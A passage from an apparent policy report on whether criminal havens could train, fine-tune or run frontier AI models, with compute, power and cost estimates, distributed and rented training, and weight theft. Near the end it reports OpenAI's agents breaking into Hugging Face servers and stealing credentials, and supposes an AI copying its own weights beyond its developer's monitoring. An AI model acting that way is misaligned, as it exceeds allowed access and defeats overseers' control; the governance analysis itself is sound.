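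Chen may never have had $15 billion to spend. Tom's Hardware's *China accuses Washington of stealing USD13 billion worth of Bitcoin* traces the coins to LuBian, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency miners, which lost them in a hack in 2020. Washington says Chen owned the wallet that held them, but his connection to LuBian is disputed. At 2020 prices the coins were worth less than $4 billion, about half the cost of the training site. If the hack took them from Chen, most of the $15 billion came from price rises after he had lost them. Still, $4 billion is a large sum, and the network did not need any of it to keep its scams going.

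The group's other purchases fit the older theories fairly well. Olson observed that capital tends to leave dictatorships for stable democracies, even when the returns there are modest. In October 2025 Britain froze 19 London properties worth more than £100 million and linked to Chen's network, according to the Laotian Times' *Cambodia’s ‘Prince Group’ Accused of Global Cybercrime with Links to Laos*. Prosecutors also list yachts, private jets and a Picasso from a New York auction house. London and New York have courts that protect owners, although in this case authorities used the same legal systems against the owners.

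However, the group did keep expensive fixed property in its haven. *Prince Group Transnational Criminal Organization (TCO)* (2025), a chart from the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, describes Chen and close associates as the ultimate owners of scam compounds. They evidently trusted their protection enough to own buildings for years. A scam compound can pay back its cost quickly, so this was a smaller gamble than a training site would be, but it is still evidence against the idea that criminals never invest in fixed property where they operate.

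The way it ended is more discouraging for a developer. Chen had advised two Cambodian prime ministers, and prosecutors say the group paid officials to leave it alone. Yet less than three months after prosecutors unsealed their charges, which is less time than a 100-day training run takes, Cambodia had arrested Chen and sent him to China. *US issues more sanctions against Prince Group scam center affiliates* (Greig, 2026) describes the company itself as dismantled.

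Some of the money was harder to catch than the man. According to Greig, executives moved funds to shell companies, relatives and assistants, and in November 2026 the American government was still adding companies to its sanctions list, 41 of them that month. The executives could move bank balances and company shares this way, but not a substation.

### Why cryptocurrency mines are different

Prince Group also had experience with buildings full of computers. Its interests in Laos included a bitcoin-mining venture, Warp Data Technology, the Laotian Times reports. Chen allegedly boasted that the mining profit was considerable "because there is no cost", which the Department of Justice takes to mean that the money behind the mines came from fraud victims. A criminal group that can run large mines in a poor country seems close to being able to train AI there.

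But bitcoin mining works very differently from AI training. A mining machine keeps guessing numbers until one meets a target set by the network. Each machine guesses independently, so a thousand machines earn the same in one hall as in fifty sheds. Miners usually join a pool, which shares out the rewards in proportion to the number of guesses each member has made. A new machine therefore starts earning within hours of being switched on, and a power cut does it little harm.

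Each mining machine costs a few thousand dollars and uses about as much power as an electric oven. Operators often install them in shipping containers with large fans, so they can move a mine by lorry and restart it wherever electricity is cheap. Suppose a miner in a haven with h = 0.5 could open after five weeks and recover half the money if protection were withdrawn. By the formula above, the mine would have to earn about 37 per cent of its cost each year, compared with 127 per cent for the training site in the same place.

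In 2021, China banned bitcoin mining while hosting more of it than any other country. The bitcoin network's computing power fell by about half within weeks. It recovered by the end of the year, largely because miners had shipped their machines to places such as Kazakhstan and the United States. When Kazakhstan then ran short of electricity, it cut the miners off, and some of them moved again. An AI training cluster that was shut down and moved twice in a year could not have finished training a model.

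The machines would be no use to an AI developer, because bitcoin-mining chips can do only one calculation. A mine's grid connection could be much more valuable. A network that already had a 200-megawatt supply, a large building and friendly officials could avoid some of the slowest parts of construction. Several American mining companies have turned their sites into AI data centres. They had to install new cooling, networking and backup power, and find tenants who could get accelerators, but they started well ahead of anyone building on empty land. A former mine would probably be the quickest place for a haven developer to start too.

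### When the host becomes the owner

Unlike the hosts discussed so far, some own part of their tenants' business and so share some of their interests. The Karen National Army, for example, has a 20 per cent stake in Shwe Kokko. Such a host loses part of the business if it drives the tenant out.

Giving the host a minority stake offers only limited protection, because a host with 20 per cent can still gain the other 80 by seizing everything. The stake also does not protect against outside threats. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Burma Warlord and Militia Tied to Cyber Scam Operations* says that the militia has benefited from its connection to Myanmar's army. The host therefore depends on the army for its own protection, and the army has since raided KK Park.

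The model gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose the yearly risk, h, is 0.5, with half coming from the host and half from everybody else. If the host became the sole owner, h would fall to 0.25, and the chance of getting through two years of building and a 100-day run would rise from 32 to 57 per cent. A militia that owned the site would still have to defend it against its neighbours, who might try harder to take it.

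The arguments from Reuter, Vernon and Olson do not apply to a national government in full control of its territory, except perhaps that a new ruler might cancel the project. Such a government can pay for the site out of taxes, so it needs no outside lender. It owns the land, so nobody can raise the rent, and it can station soldiers at the gate. If h falls to 0.02, a two-year building programme followed by a 100-day run has a 96 per cent chance of escaping seizure.

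Such a government might not even want a profit. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), Tyler Cowen objects to Olson that real dictators such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit-maximising businesses. Olson also thought that most of the cost of autocrats came from their appetite for military power, prestige and larger domains. A ruler who wanted a frontier model for those reasons could build the site at a loss, so calculating yearly income would not help predict whether it would be built.

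Most of today's hosts would struggle to pay for such a site themselves. A site for one training run the size of Grok 4's would cost $8 billion, which is nearly as much as Cambodia's government spends in a year, or about half of Laos's yearly economic output. No militia on the Thai border could pay for it without selling most of the project to someone else, who would then face the same risks as any other tenant.

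Russia could afford an $8 billion training site, which would cost less than half a per cent of its economy. It also has the engineers and the electricity, and its government already tolerates gangs that are good at smuggling and hacking. If the Kremlin paid for the site and used those gangs to buy the chips, this would be a state programme with criminal suppliers. Its main difficulty would be getting more than a hundred thousand chips, and the insecurity of criminal havens would not be a reason to expect it to fail.

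## Whether training can be made smaller, spread out or rented

A developer who cannot get 146,000 H100s into one building could wait until the job needs fewer chips, spread the chips over many sites, or rent somebody else's. The fourth premise is that none of these options gives the same result more cheaply.

### How quickly the computing requirement falls

Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress", because better training data may account for most of it. A new method that produces the same test scores with a third of the operations is a threefold gain. A developer can use that gain to train an equally able model for less money, or a better one for the same money.

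One common way to measure the rate is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with less computing than any earlier one, and see how quickly the required computing falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses this method as a check and requires only three models for a trend line. Developers often don't publish how much computing they used, so there is little data. Ho found estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

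*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares well-known estimates from Epoch AI, Dario Amodei and *The Price of Progress* (2025), which all lie between about threefold and fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei was guessing and *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of training them.

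Other estimates are much further apart, partly because they count different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts the gain at about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same. Ho also counts better data and the training that follows pretraining, and guesses tenfold, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how little compute later models needed to match earlier ones. Its 60-fold figure, which would halve the compute required every two months, depends on weights that the author chose by judgement. The broader measures are more relevant here, because a developer in a haven could use better data as readily as better algorithms, but they are also the least certain.

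If the requirement falls threefold a year, a 100-day run that matches Grok 4 needs 146,000 ÷ 3ᵗ H100s t years after Grok 4's release in July 2025. The number falls to 10,000 after about 2.4 years, at the end of 2027, and to 1,000 after about 4.5 years, at the beginning of 2030. The table shows the same calculation for the other rates.

| Yearly fall in computing needed | Source of the rate | Years until 10,000 H100s are enough | Years until 1,000 are enough |
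|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | Gundlach | 5.7 | 10.6 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 2.4 | 4.5 |
| 10-fold | Epoch AI | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| 60-fold | MIRI | 0.7 | 1.2 |

Even on the threefold estimate, the run would need only about 31,000 H100s by December 2026. A site with 10,000 would use an average of 13 megawatts including cooling, which is less than Thailand used to sell across the Myanmar border. A thousand H100s would fit in 125 servers and could run on one tanker of diesel every four days. They would cost about $55 million at the full-sized site's cost per chip, and the Gatekeeper smugglers ordered seven times that many chips. A large scam network could plausibly put together a site of that size.

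The fall may not continue at the same pace, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its estimated gains, measured on a logarithmic scale, to two changes. One was the move from an older design to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both bring greater gains in larger runs. A modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The paper extrapolates from there to 10²³, far beyond the scale of its experiments.

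If they are right, the measured gains would have been much smaller without the growth in computing, as Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out. Existing methods would still help a developer in a haven, because even the 1,000-chip run would use 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, easily enough to benefit from both changes. But if a ban stopped the largest runs from growing, the computing requirement might fall more slowly in future, and the developer would have to wait longer before a small run was enough.

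### A moving frontier and a fixed danger

A model that only matched Grok 4 in 2030 would no longer be at the frontier. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, the largest would use about 50 times as many operations as Grok 4 by the time 10,000 H100s could train a model to match it, and about 1,500 times as many by the time 1,000 could. The leading companies would also have the new methods, usually before anyone else. So as long as they keep building bigger sites, falling requirements will not make havens better suited to frontier training.

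A ban would change this by largely halting progress at the frontier. A developer in a haven could then eventually match the best lawful model and perhaps surpass it.

Some abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, also stay dangerous however good newer models become. If governments fear that ability most, and it takes a model of about Grok 4's level (an assumption for illustration only), the poor fit between havens and training would be temporary and might last only a few years. *The Closing Window* (2026) considers a more extreme case, in which a single consumer chip is enough and controls on computing would probably stop working. If the threefold trend continued, one H100 could train a model of Grok 4's level in 100 days by around 2036, though nobody knows whether the trend can last that long.

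Other dangers depend on what models everyone else has. A model that finds flaws in software is less useful to a criminal once defenders have used a better model to find and fix the same flaws. A developer who is several years behind may therefore never build a model that is dangerous in this way.

### Learning from a stronger model's answers

A late starter can also save computing by training its own model on a stronger one's answers, which is usually called distillation. Ho gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the original model's ability with 3 per cent of the computing. But DistilBERT was a small language model, and a modern one has to be good at far more things.

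For general-purpose models, Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) finds weak evidence that distillation cuts the compute needed for training several-fold. Distillation needs little data. About 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) are enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. A fivefold reduction would cut 146,000 H100s to about 29,000. Multiplying that reduction by the larger rates in the table would be a mistake because those rates probably include some distillation already.

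Small copies lose a lot of ability. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on its answers scored 72.6 per cent, but one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Copies can also do better on the tests their developers had in mind than on other work. They probably still need training by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of task, which takes additional computing and expertise. Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing.

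Copying also requires access to a better model. The leading companies can keep their strongest models to themselves or sell them only to customers they trust, and under a ban there might be no new ones to learn from. A developer could still learn from an open-weight model, but anyone who has its weights can run it directly, which is much easier than training an imitation.

### How separate sites can train one model

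Distributed training would remove the need for one enormous building. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between big companies that link their own data centres and groups that pool machines over the internet. Linking data centres already works well. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two sites about 1,000 kilometres apart, at more than 96 per cent of the speed of a single site. But this would not help a developer in a haven much, because they would have trouble filling even one such data centre. The more serious objection is that they could pool machines over the internet.

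The main obstacle to spreading out training is the internet connection, because chips in an ordinary run have to combine their results after every step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that with a typical home connection, each exchange of results for a model as big as DeepSeek V3 would take about eight days, and the whole run would take 5,000 years.

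The solution is to exchange results less often. Each site keeps a full copy of the model and trains it on a different share of the data for dozens or hundreds of steps, then sends out the changes to its weights. The sites average these changes, update their copies and continue training from the same new weights. They can also make the messages much smaller by rounding the numbers and holding back small changes until they add up to larger ones.

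Training this way wastes some work because the copies drift apart between exchanges, and the waste grows with the number of sites. According to Epoch AI, going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the computing by 1.5. A rough extrapolation to 10,000 sites suggests that the developer would need six times as much computing for the same result.

Some groups split the model instead, so that each machine holds a few of its layers and passes results to the next. This lets someone contribute a single chip, but the machines have to stay in almost constant contact.

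The later stages of training are easier to spread out. In much of that work, the model attempts problems and a program scores the answers, so separate machines can make the attempts without waiting for one another. Prime Intellect, an American start-up, used more than 800 machines in this way to train INTELLECT-2. But it started from a model that Alibaba had already pretrained, and pretraining would be the hardest stage to carry out in a haven.

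### The largest distributed runs so far

The table lists the best-known pretraining runs done over the internet. The numbers of operations are estimated with the usual rule of six per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,000 times as many |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10²³ | 1,700 times as many |
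| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10²³ | 1,000 times as many |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10²⁰ | 760,000 times as many |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the most impressive of these runs, which anyone with suitable equipment could join or leave. Up to 20 contributors took part at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. They repeatedly trained for 20 minutes and then exchanged results for about 70 seconds, so the chips were working 94.5 per cent of the time. In the earlier INTELLECT-1 run, which trained a much smaller model, the figure was about 82 per cent.

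The finished model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, while Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 65.6 per cent after ordinary training on nearly twice as much data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect because the data and methods differed. The result is still good evidence that training over the internet can produce a competent model, but Llama 2 came out in 2023 and frontier models have improved greatly since then.

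Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but its training was never finished. In *Orion-100B*, the company's own report on the run, Cruz says that it used 48 older A100 chips in five American data centres and trained at about 65 per cent of the speed of a single site. The company stopped the run after two days to save money, when the model had been trained on about a thousandth as much data as Covenant-72B. The run shows that training across several sites works technically at this size, but it gives very little evidence of how good the finished model would have been.

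Distributed runs have been growing about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. Epoch AI calculates that distributed training would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. It doesn't expect this, because it thinks volunteers and start-ups are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Getting enough chips seems to be a bigger problem than bandwidth.

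### What spreading out does not reduce

Spreading out a training run wastes some work, so the developer needs more chips in total. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) estimates that a run of 10²⁵ operations over ordinary internet connections would cost about three times as much as one at a single site, but would still be feasible. Rahman recommends chip tracking and whistleblower programmes in response.

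A run the size of Grok 4's is 50 times larger than that. If the losses followed Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, dividing the run among 100 sites would take about 2.5 times as much computing, or some 360,000 H100s. Each site would hold 3,600 chips and need about 6 megawatts of power. At the same cost per chip as before, the total cost would be nearly $20 billion instead of $8 billion. The developer would no longer need a large building, but would have to smuggle in many more chips.

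Splitting a run among sites does not reduce the total energy it needs either. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt run divided among a dozen sites, each of which needs a manageable share of the power, but the total is still 10 gigawatts. Splitting the run would be an advantage in a haven, because generators could power small sites but not a single large one. But somebody would have to deliver fuel to every site, and each would need its own cooling, spare parts, guards and technicians. A central team would also have to coordinate the whole run.

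Spreading training across sites would help most with reliability. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which groups of chips train independently and a central program combines their results without making the groups wait for each other. The models were about as good as those from standard training, and the system kept working through constant simulated hardware failures. A developer using something similar could lose a site to a power cut or a raid and keep training at the others. This weakens the claim that frontier training needs steady power in one place.

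Spreading training across several sites helps less with the danger that a host will withdraw its protection. If all the sites were in one militia's territory, that militia could close them all. If they were in several territories, the developer would have to pay and trust several hosts. In the most developed method, each site also holds a complete copy of the model, so any host could steal it.

More fundamentally, distributed training would do more to reduce the need for havens than to make them suitable. If small sites became good enough for frontier training, a developer would have less need for a militia's protection, because small sites attract less attention wherever they are.

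### Four engineers in Malaysia

The cheapest way to get a large computing site is to rent one. The Diplomat's *Can Malaysia Avoid Becoming a Loophole in the Global AI Ecosystem?* summarises a Wall Street Journal report about four Chinese engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur in March 2025 with about 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives. They reportedly rented around 300 servers with Nvidia chips at a local data centre, ran their training there and flew home with the results.

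The engineers packed drives holding 80 terabytes of data in their luggage and took them to the servers, so they did not need to smuggle chips past American export controls. If the data was plain text, it would come to roughly 20 trillion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek V3.

It was not a frontier training run, though. With eight chips each, 300 servers would hold 2,400 chips, less than 2 per cent of the number needed to complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 100 days. But in that time, 2,400 H100s could do more than twice the computing used to train DeepSeek V3. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $12 million and require no construction.

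The engineers may not have broken any Malaysian law. The trade ministry said it was looking into the matter, but Malaysia did not treat Nvidia servers as controlled goods at the time, and a data centre could rent them to almost anyone. The government body responsible for data centres existed mainly to help the industry grow and had no specific duty to check what customers did with the computing power.

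### Data-centre hubs or criminal enclaves

A lightly supervised hub such as Malaysia already has nearly everything that a criminal enclave lacks, including installed chips, power lines, chillers and technicians. In early 2026, DayOne's site in Johor alone had about twice as many H100-equivalents as a Grok 4-sized run needs. A tenant there could rent enough computing power for the run for about $0.7 billion instead of spending $8 billion on a site, and could take the weights away when it finished. Ordinary courts and police would protect the equipment without knowing what it was being used for.

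But a hub has much more to lose than a militia. The Diplomat puts investment related to data centres in Malaysia at about $43.6 billion since 2021. A government with that much at stake would be foolish to risk it for one customer, and Washington can pressure it by restricting chips, as it did in November 2026. The data centre's owner can also cut off a tenant within minutes, and the tenant has no armed men to stop it.

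A secret frontier run in a hub is physically possible, but its size would make it very hard to arrange commercially. Very few companies can rent out 146,000 accelerators at once, and they usually promise that much capacity to well-known customers years ahead. An unknown customer who asked for half of the Johor site would have to explain who it was and where the $0.7 billion came from. Bankers, lawyers and the chip supplier would probably all look into the deal.

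A training run on a few thousand chips is clearly more likely to happen in a hub than in a criminal enclave. The Malaysian case shows how simple this can be, and there is no comparable example from an enclave. Renting in a hub will probably remain easier than building in an enclave until the hubs start checking their customers properly.

A criminal group could also use both, living in a haven, where nobody will arrest its members, and renting its computing in a hub through a company with a respectable name. Ransomware gangs already do much the same with ordinary servers. The haven would then matter to the crime, but the training would still take place in the hub, so a raid on the haven would find the group's members and their laptops but not the computers used for training.

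### What customer checks change

The Diplomat suggests that data centres should have to verify who their clients are, record where training data comes from and flag sensitive uses. Banks follow similar "know your customer" rules against money laundering. A company that rents out computing has one advantage over a bank, because it controls the machines. Without reading a customer's files, it can see how many chips the customer is using and whether those chips have all been working on one job for weeks.

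Dishonest customers could still get through. The buyer in the Super Micro case seemed legitimate for two years, according to prosecutors, and a shell company could rent servers as easily as it could buy them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a customer might also divide a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up large deposits. That customer would have to deceive several companies instead of one and pay for the computing that distributed training wastes.

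Checks are therefore strongest against the biggest runs, which stand out and which few companies could host, and they get weaker as runs need less computing power. A customer who wants 1,000 chips for three months looks much like a university or an ordinary start-up, and a large cloud company has many customers of that size. Strict checks in every hub would make criminal enclaves more attractive by comparison, but only to developers whose runs were small enough to fit there.

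## What it takes to host, fine-tune and run a model someone else trained

A criminal group that only wants to use AI can start from weights someone else paid to train. It can host them for download, fine-tune them, or run them. Havens should suit this work much better than frontier training because it takes little equipment. The amount depends on the model, and the calculations below again assume a trillion parameters at one byte each, or one terabyte.

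### Storing and sharing the weights

RAND (2024), an American research institute, put the size of leading models in the terabytes in a report on protecting weights. Large hard disks now hold more than 20 terabytes, so one costing several hundred dollars could store even the 10-trillion-parameter model Elon Musk has described. At 100 megabits a second, a common home broadband speed, the trillion-parameter file would take about 22 hours to download.

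A line ten times as fast would take three months to send the file to a thousand customers. People who share large files usually avoid this by having each downloader pass pieces on to others. Meta's first Llama model spread that way after someone leaked it in 2023. By 2024 RAND knew of one, or arguably two, irreversible leaks of leading models, citing reports about Meta and the French company Mistral. Once a file has spread this far, raiding any one server achieves little, so a haven's protection matters most to whoever publishes the file first.

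### Running one copy

The chips have to read the weights to produce each token, so the whole file should be in their own fast memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of this memory. Thirteen H100s could hold the file, but a server usually contains eight, so the operator would use two servers. Their 16 chips have 1,280 gigabytes in total, which leaves 280 for conversations in progress.

At 1,275 watts per chip, the two servers would use about 20 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric heaters. Strong air conditioning can remove that much heat, and a small diesel generator could supply the power with about 120 litres of fuel a day. The road tanker described earlier would fuel these servers for eight months, compared with 38 minutes for a Grok 4-sized training run. At the prices used earlier for smuggled and rented chips, the servers would cost about $560,000 to buy or $280,000 a year to rent.

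The chips can produce the next token of many conversations each time they read the weights, so a busy copy is much more efficient than an idle one. If the two servers produce 1,000 tokens a second across all their conversations, which seems reasonable for a model of this size, they produce 86 million tokens a day, or about 65 million words. At rental prices, that costs $9 per million tokens. RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than $5 per million tokens, which is the same order of magnitude.

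Writing 65 million words a day would take 6,500 people if each wrote 10,000. Reading victims' replies would take up some of the model's capacity, but one copy could still handle the messages of a large scam compound.

A power cut does little harm to this kind of work, because the operator can restart the servers, load the weights from disk within minutes and lose only the replies in progress. Copies of the model run independently, so an operator with ten could put each in a different building. By the earlier formula, if protection lasts two years on average, an operator who starts running a pair of servers after two weeks and recovers half their cost on leaving would need to earn about 36 per cent of the full cost a year after expenses, or about $200,000. A training site costing $8 billion would need to earn 127 per cent.

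Ordinary companies already run models that someone else trained. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for their developers, investigated a break-in to its systems in July 2026. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it ran the analysis on its own equipment with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, so that the attacker's data and the stolen credentials stayed inside the company. Criminals would also value running a model themselves, since no outside supplier could read their conversations or close their account.

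### Fine-tuning it

Of the usual six operations per parameter per token, two process the token and about four work out how the parameter should change. Fine-tuning the example model on 100 million tokens, or roughly the text of 750 long novels, would therefore take:

6 × 10¹² × 10⁸ = 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This is about a millionth of the computing used to train Grok 4. The 16 chips that run the model could do the arithmetic in 26 hours at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

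They would not have enough memory to adjust every weight, though. The training program also has to store the latest proposed change to each weight and a record of earlier changes, which typically brings the total to about 16 bytes per weight. The example model would need 16 terabytes of memory, or 200 H100s. Those chips could finish the arithmetic in about two hours, and renting them for a day would cost less than $10,000. Developers can often leave the original weights alone and train a much smaller set of extra ones instead, which takes only a little more memory than running the model.

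| Activity | H100s | Power | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store the weights | None | A few watts | Any | Several hundred dollars |
| Run one copy | 16 | 20 kW | Continuous | $280,000 a year in rent |
| Fine-tune every weight on 100 million tokens | 200 | 260 kW | Less than a day | Less than $10,000 |
| Train a model like Grok 4 | 146,000 | 190 MW | 100 days | $0.7 billion in rent |

Fine-tuning on this scale can teach a model a style of writing, a specialised vocabulary or the contents of a set of documents, but it is much less likely to give the model a general ability it lacks. Larger jobs still take little compute compared with pretraining. Training the example model on 4 billion tokens, the amount needed to distil DeepSeek-R1, would take 200 H100s three or four days. A few competent engineers could do the necessary work of choosing good examples and checking the results.

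These figures are only good to an order of magnitude. The leading companies rarely publish the size of their models, and a model with 10 trillion parameters would need about 20 servers and 200 kilowatts. But many recent models are sparse, using only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek V3 uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion. A sparse model still needs memory for all its weights but far fewer operations, so the same servers can produce more text. Operators can also compress the weights, usually with a small loss of quality, and newer chips have more memory. One server with eight Nvidia B300 chips could hold the example model with room to spare.

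### How far twenty megawatts would go

Thailand used to sell about 20 megawatts of power across the Myanmar border, enough to run around 15,000 H100s and their cooling. Those chips could run just under a thousand copies of the example model, which together could generate about a million tokens a second. That is far more than all the scam compounds in the region combined could use for messages.

An operator would run out of chips long before reaching that many copies. Fifteen thousand H100s would cost more than $500 million at $35,000 each, and the smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper ordered fewer than half that many. A criminal group is more likely to have a few dozen chips, or a few hundred if it is rich.

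A few hundred chips could generate a great many messages, but other work uses tokens much faster. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers. If a hard problem takes 50,000 tokens, one copy of the model can solve about 1,700 a day. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, may run for hours. At 50 tokens a second, it uses more than 4 million tokens a day, so one copy could support only about 20 agents at once. Running 10,000 agents at once would take 500 copies, which would need 8,000 H100s and more than 10 megawatts.

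Limited computing power reduces some dangers much more than others. A person who wants help with a biological weapon may need only a few hundred long answers, which one copy of the model could produce in a day. Using the model to search thousands of companies' networks for weaknesses, or to speed up AI research, takes far more computing. Even the 15,000-chip site would have less than 1 per cent of the computing OpenAI had at the end of 2025. A thief with a copy of OpenAI's best model could use it for the same tasks as the company, but for far fewer at once.

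### Stolen models go out of date

Someone who steals a model gets it as it was on the day of the theft. Its developer keeps fixing faults, adding abilities and improving the software that lets the model search the web or use other programs, but the thief gets none of these updates. Further training could make up for only some of them.

Free open-weight models are the bigger threat to a stolen model's value. The best are only some months behind the frontier. If a thief takes a year to find a use for a stolen model, anyone may be able to download a better one by then, without risking arrest.

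An old model is as useful for building a biological weapon as it was when it was new, and stolen weights would keep more of their value if a ban stopped developers from training better models.

### Why anyone would steal weights

Since open-weight models are free, a thief must want something those models don't offer. Banerjee goes through the possible motives in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and, by Banerjee's own account, hasty blog post. The motive that best fits ordinary criminals is the freedom to misuse a frontier model. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and they can watch for misuse and close accounts. A thief with a private copy escapes that monitoring and may be able to undo the training too. RAND thought that, besides the weights, a thief would need only computing power for inference and knowledge of the network's structure.

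Selling access to the public is a less convincing motive. Banerjee doubts that even the Russian state could match OpenAI's prices, because it has too few chips and would operate on a smaller scale. An unreleased model might attract customers at first, but its developer would probably respond by releasing its best model. The developer could also find out where the model came from. If it had trained the model to react unusually to a secret phrase, for example, it could try that phrase on the suspicious service.

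A rival government has a stronger motive to steal a model, since it could use the model in its own AI research before the public had anything as good. Banerjee imagines an unreleased model that makes such research five times as fast. But the government could not learn from the weights how to train the next model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* explains that this knowledge is scattered across source code, documents, experimental systems and employees' minds. Banerjee makes a similar point but suspects that anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken many of those secrets too.

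Someone might also steal a model to sell it to a government. Banerjee guesses that a state might pay $100 million or more, but gives reasons to doubt it, including the small gap between open-weight models and the frontier. Activists might steal a model to publish it, though Banerjee considers this very unlikely. An AI system might also copy its own weights to a place where its developer could not monitor it.

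### How well developers protect their models

RAND's 2024 report drew on interviews with 32 experts to describe five levels of security. A company at the third level could probably stop criminal syndicates and dishonest employees. The fourth level should stop most operations by the leading state hackers, and the fifth should stop even their highest-priority ones. The report also listed 38 ways of attacking a company that had only basic security. RAND judged that only eight of them were too difficult for criminals and insiders but possible for more capable attackers.

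Security has improved since then. In May 2025 Anthropic said that the new protections for its strongest model should stop criminal groups, though it did not promise the same for sophisticated insiders or the most capable states. The size of the weights also helps defenders. An employee can't memorise a terabyte of numbers the way they can remember an idea, and a company has a better chance of noticing a file that large being copied out.

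Data centres are not on track to resist advanced state attackers, according to *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts. It predicts that companies will spend too little on security, because other people would bear much of the harm from a theft. Companies also share many buildings, and facilities that rent space to several companies hold about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, according to Shah and Feldman (2026) in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*. The American government introduced a rule in January 2025 on where companies could store weights and how they had to protect them, but Shah and Feldman describe it as effectively dead.

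The best recent evidence about criminals comes from two hacks in October 2026 of Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs models for more than 10,000 customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that a limited number of accounts lost "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Financially motivated criminals therefore did reach model weights on a commercial service, but they probably gained little that they couldn't have downloaded, because the models belonged to customers and Fireworks mainly runs open-weight ones.

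Thieves have also taken AI companies' code. In May 2026 Mistral confirmed an attack in which hackers said they had copied 5 gigabytes of its code, about a two-hundredth of the size of the example model's weights. *Cyberattaque contre Mistral AI* (Durand, 2026) reported that they wanted $25,000 for the files. Mistral replied that the material was not critical. In September someone advertised Mistral's source code on a crime forum, and Mistral denied any intrusion (Baba Aissa, 2026, *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source*). *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on offer looked much like the material from May.

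Mistral was one of more than a thousand victims of a hacking group called TeamPCP. Mon Guide Finance's *Mistral AI et la Commission européenne parmi les victimes de TeamPCP* (2026) reports that Australian police arrested two people, aged 21 and 23, in August, and that prosecutors charged them as core members of the group. They were in Western Australia, which is not a haven, so police could arrest them.

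In September 2026, the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's model Claude to get into OpenAI's private code, according to International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026). The firm was testing OpenAI's security, but criminals can use AI to look for the same kinds of weakness.

In an odder breach, OpenAI's own agents broke into 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials and downloaded four private collections of code, as OpenAI admitted in a technical report. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. This makes Banerjee's idea that a model might be the thief more plausible, although stealing credentials is a much smaller feat than moving a terabyte of weights.

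Outsiders can sometimes use a restricted model without taking its weights. Members of a private online forum reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026, on the day the company announced its limited release. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says they kept using it regularly, though not for hacking. Anthropic could cut off these users once it found them, but it could not shut down a copy on someone else's servers.

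The thieves in these cases got code, passwords and unfinished models, which are worth much less than a complete frontier model. But the public may not hear about the worst thefts. Most AI companies had no duty to report break-ins when IAPS wrote its report, and OpenAI did not tell the authorities about a serious one in 2023 because it thought the hacker was acting alone.

### Whether criminals would keep the weights or sell them

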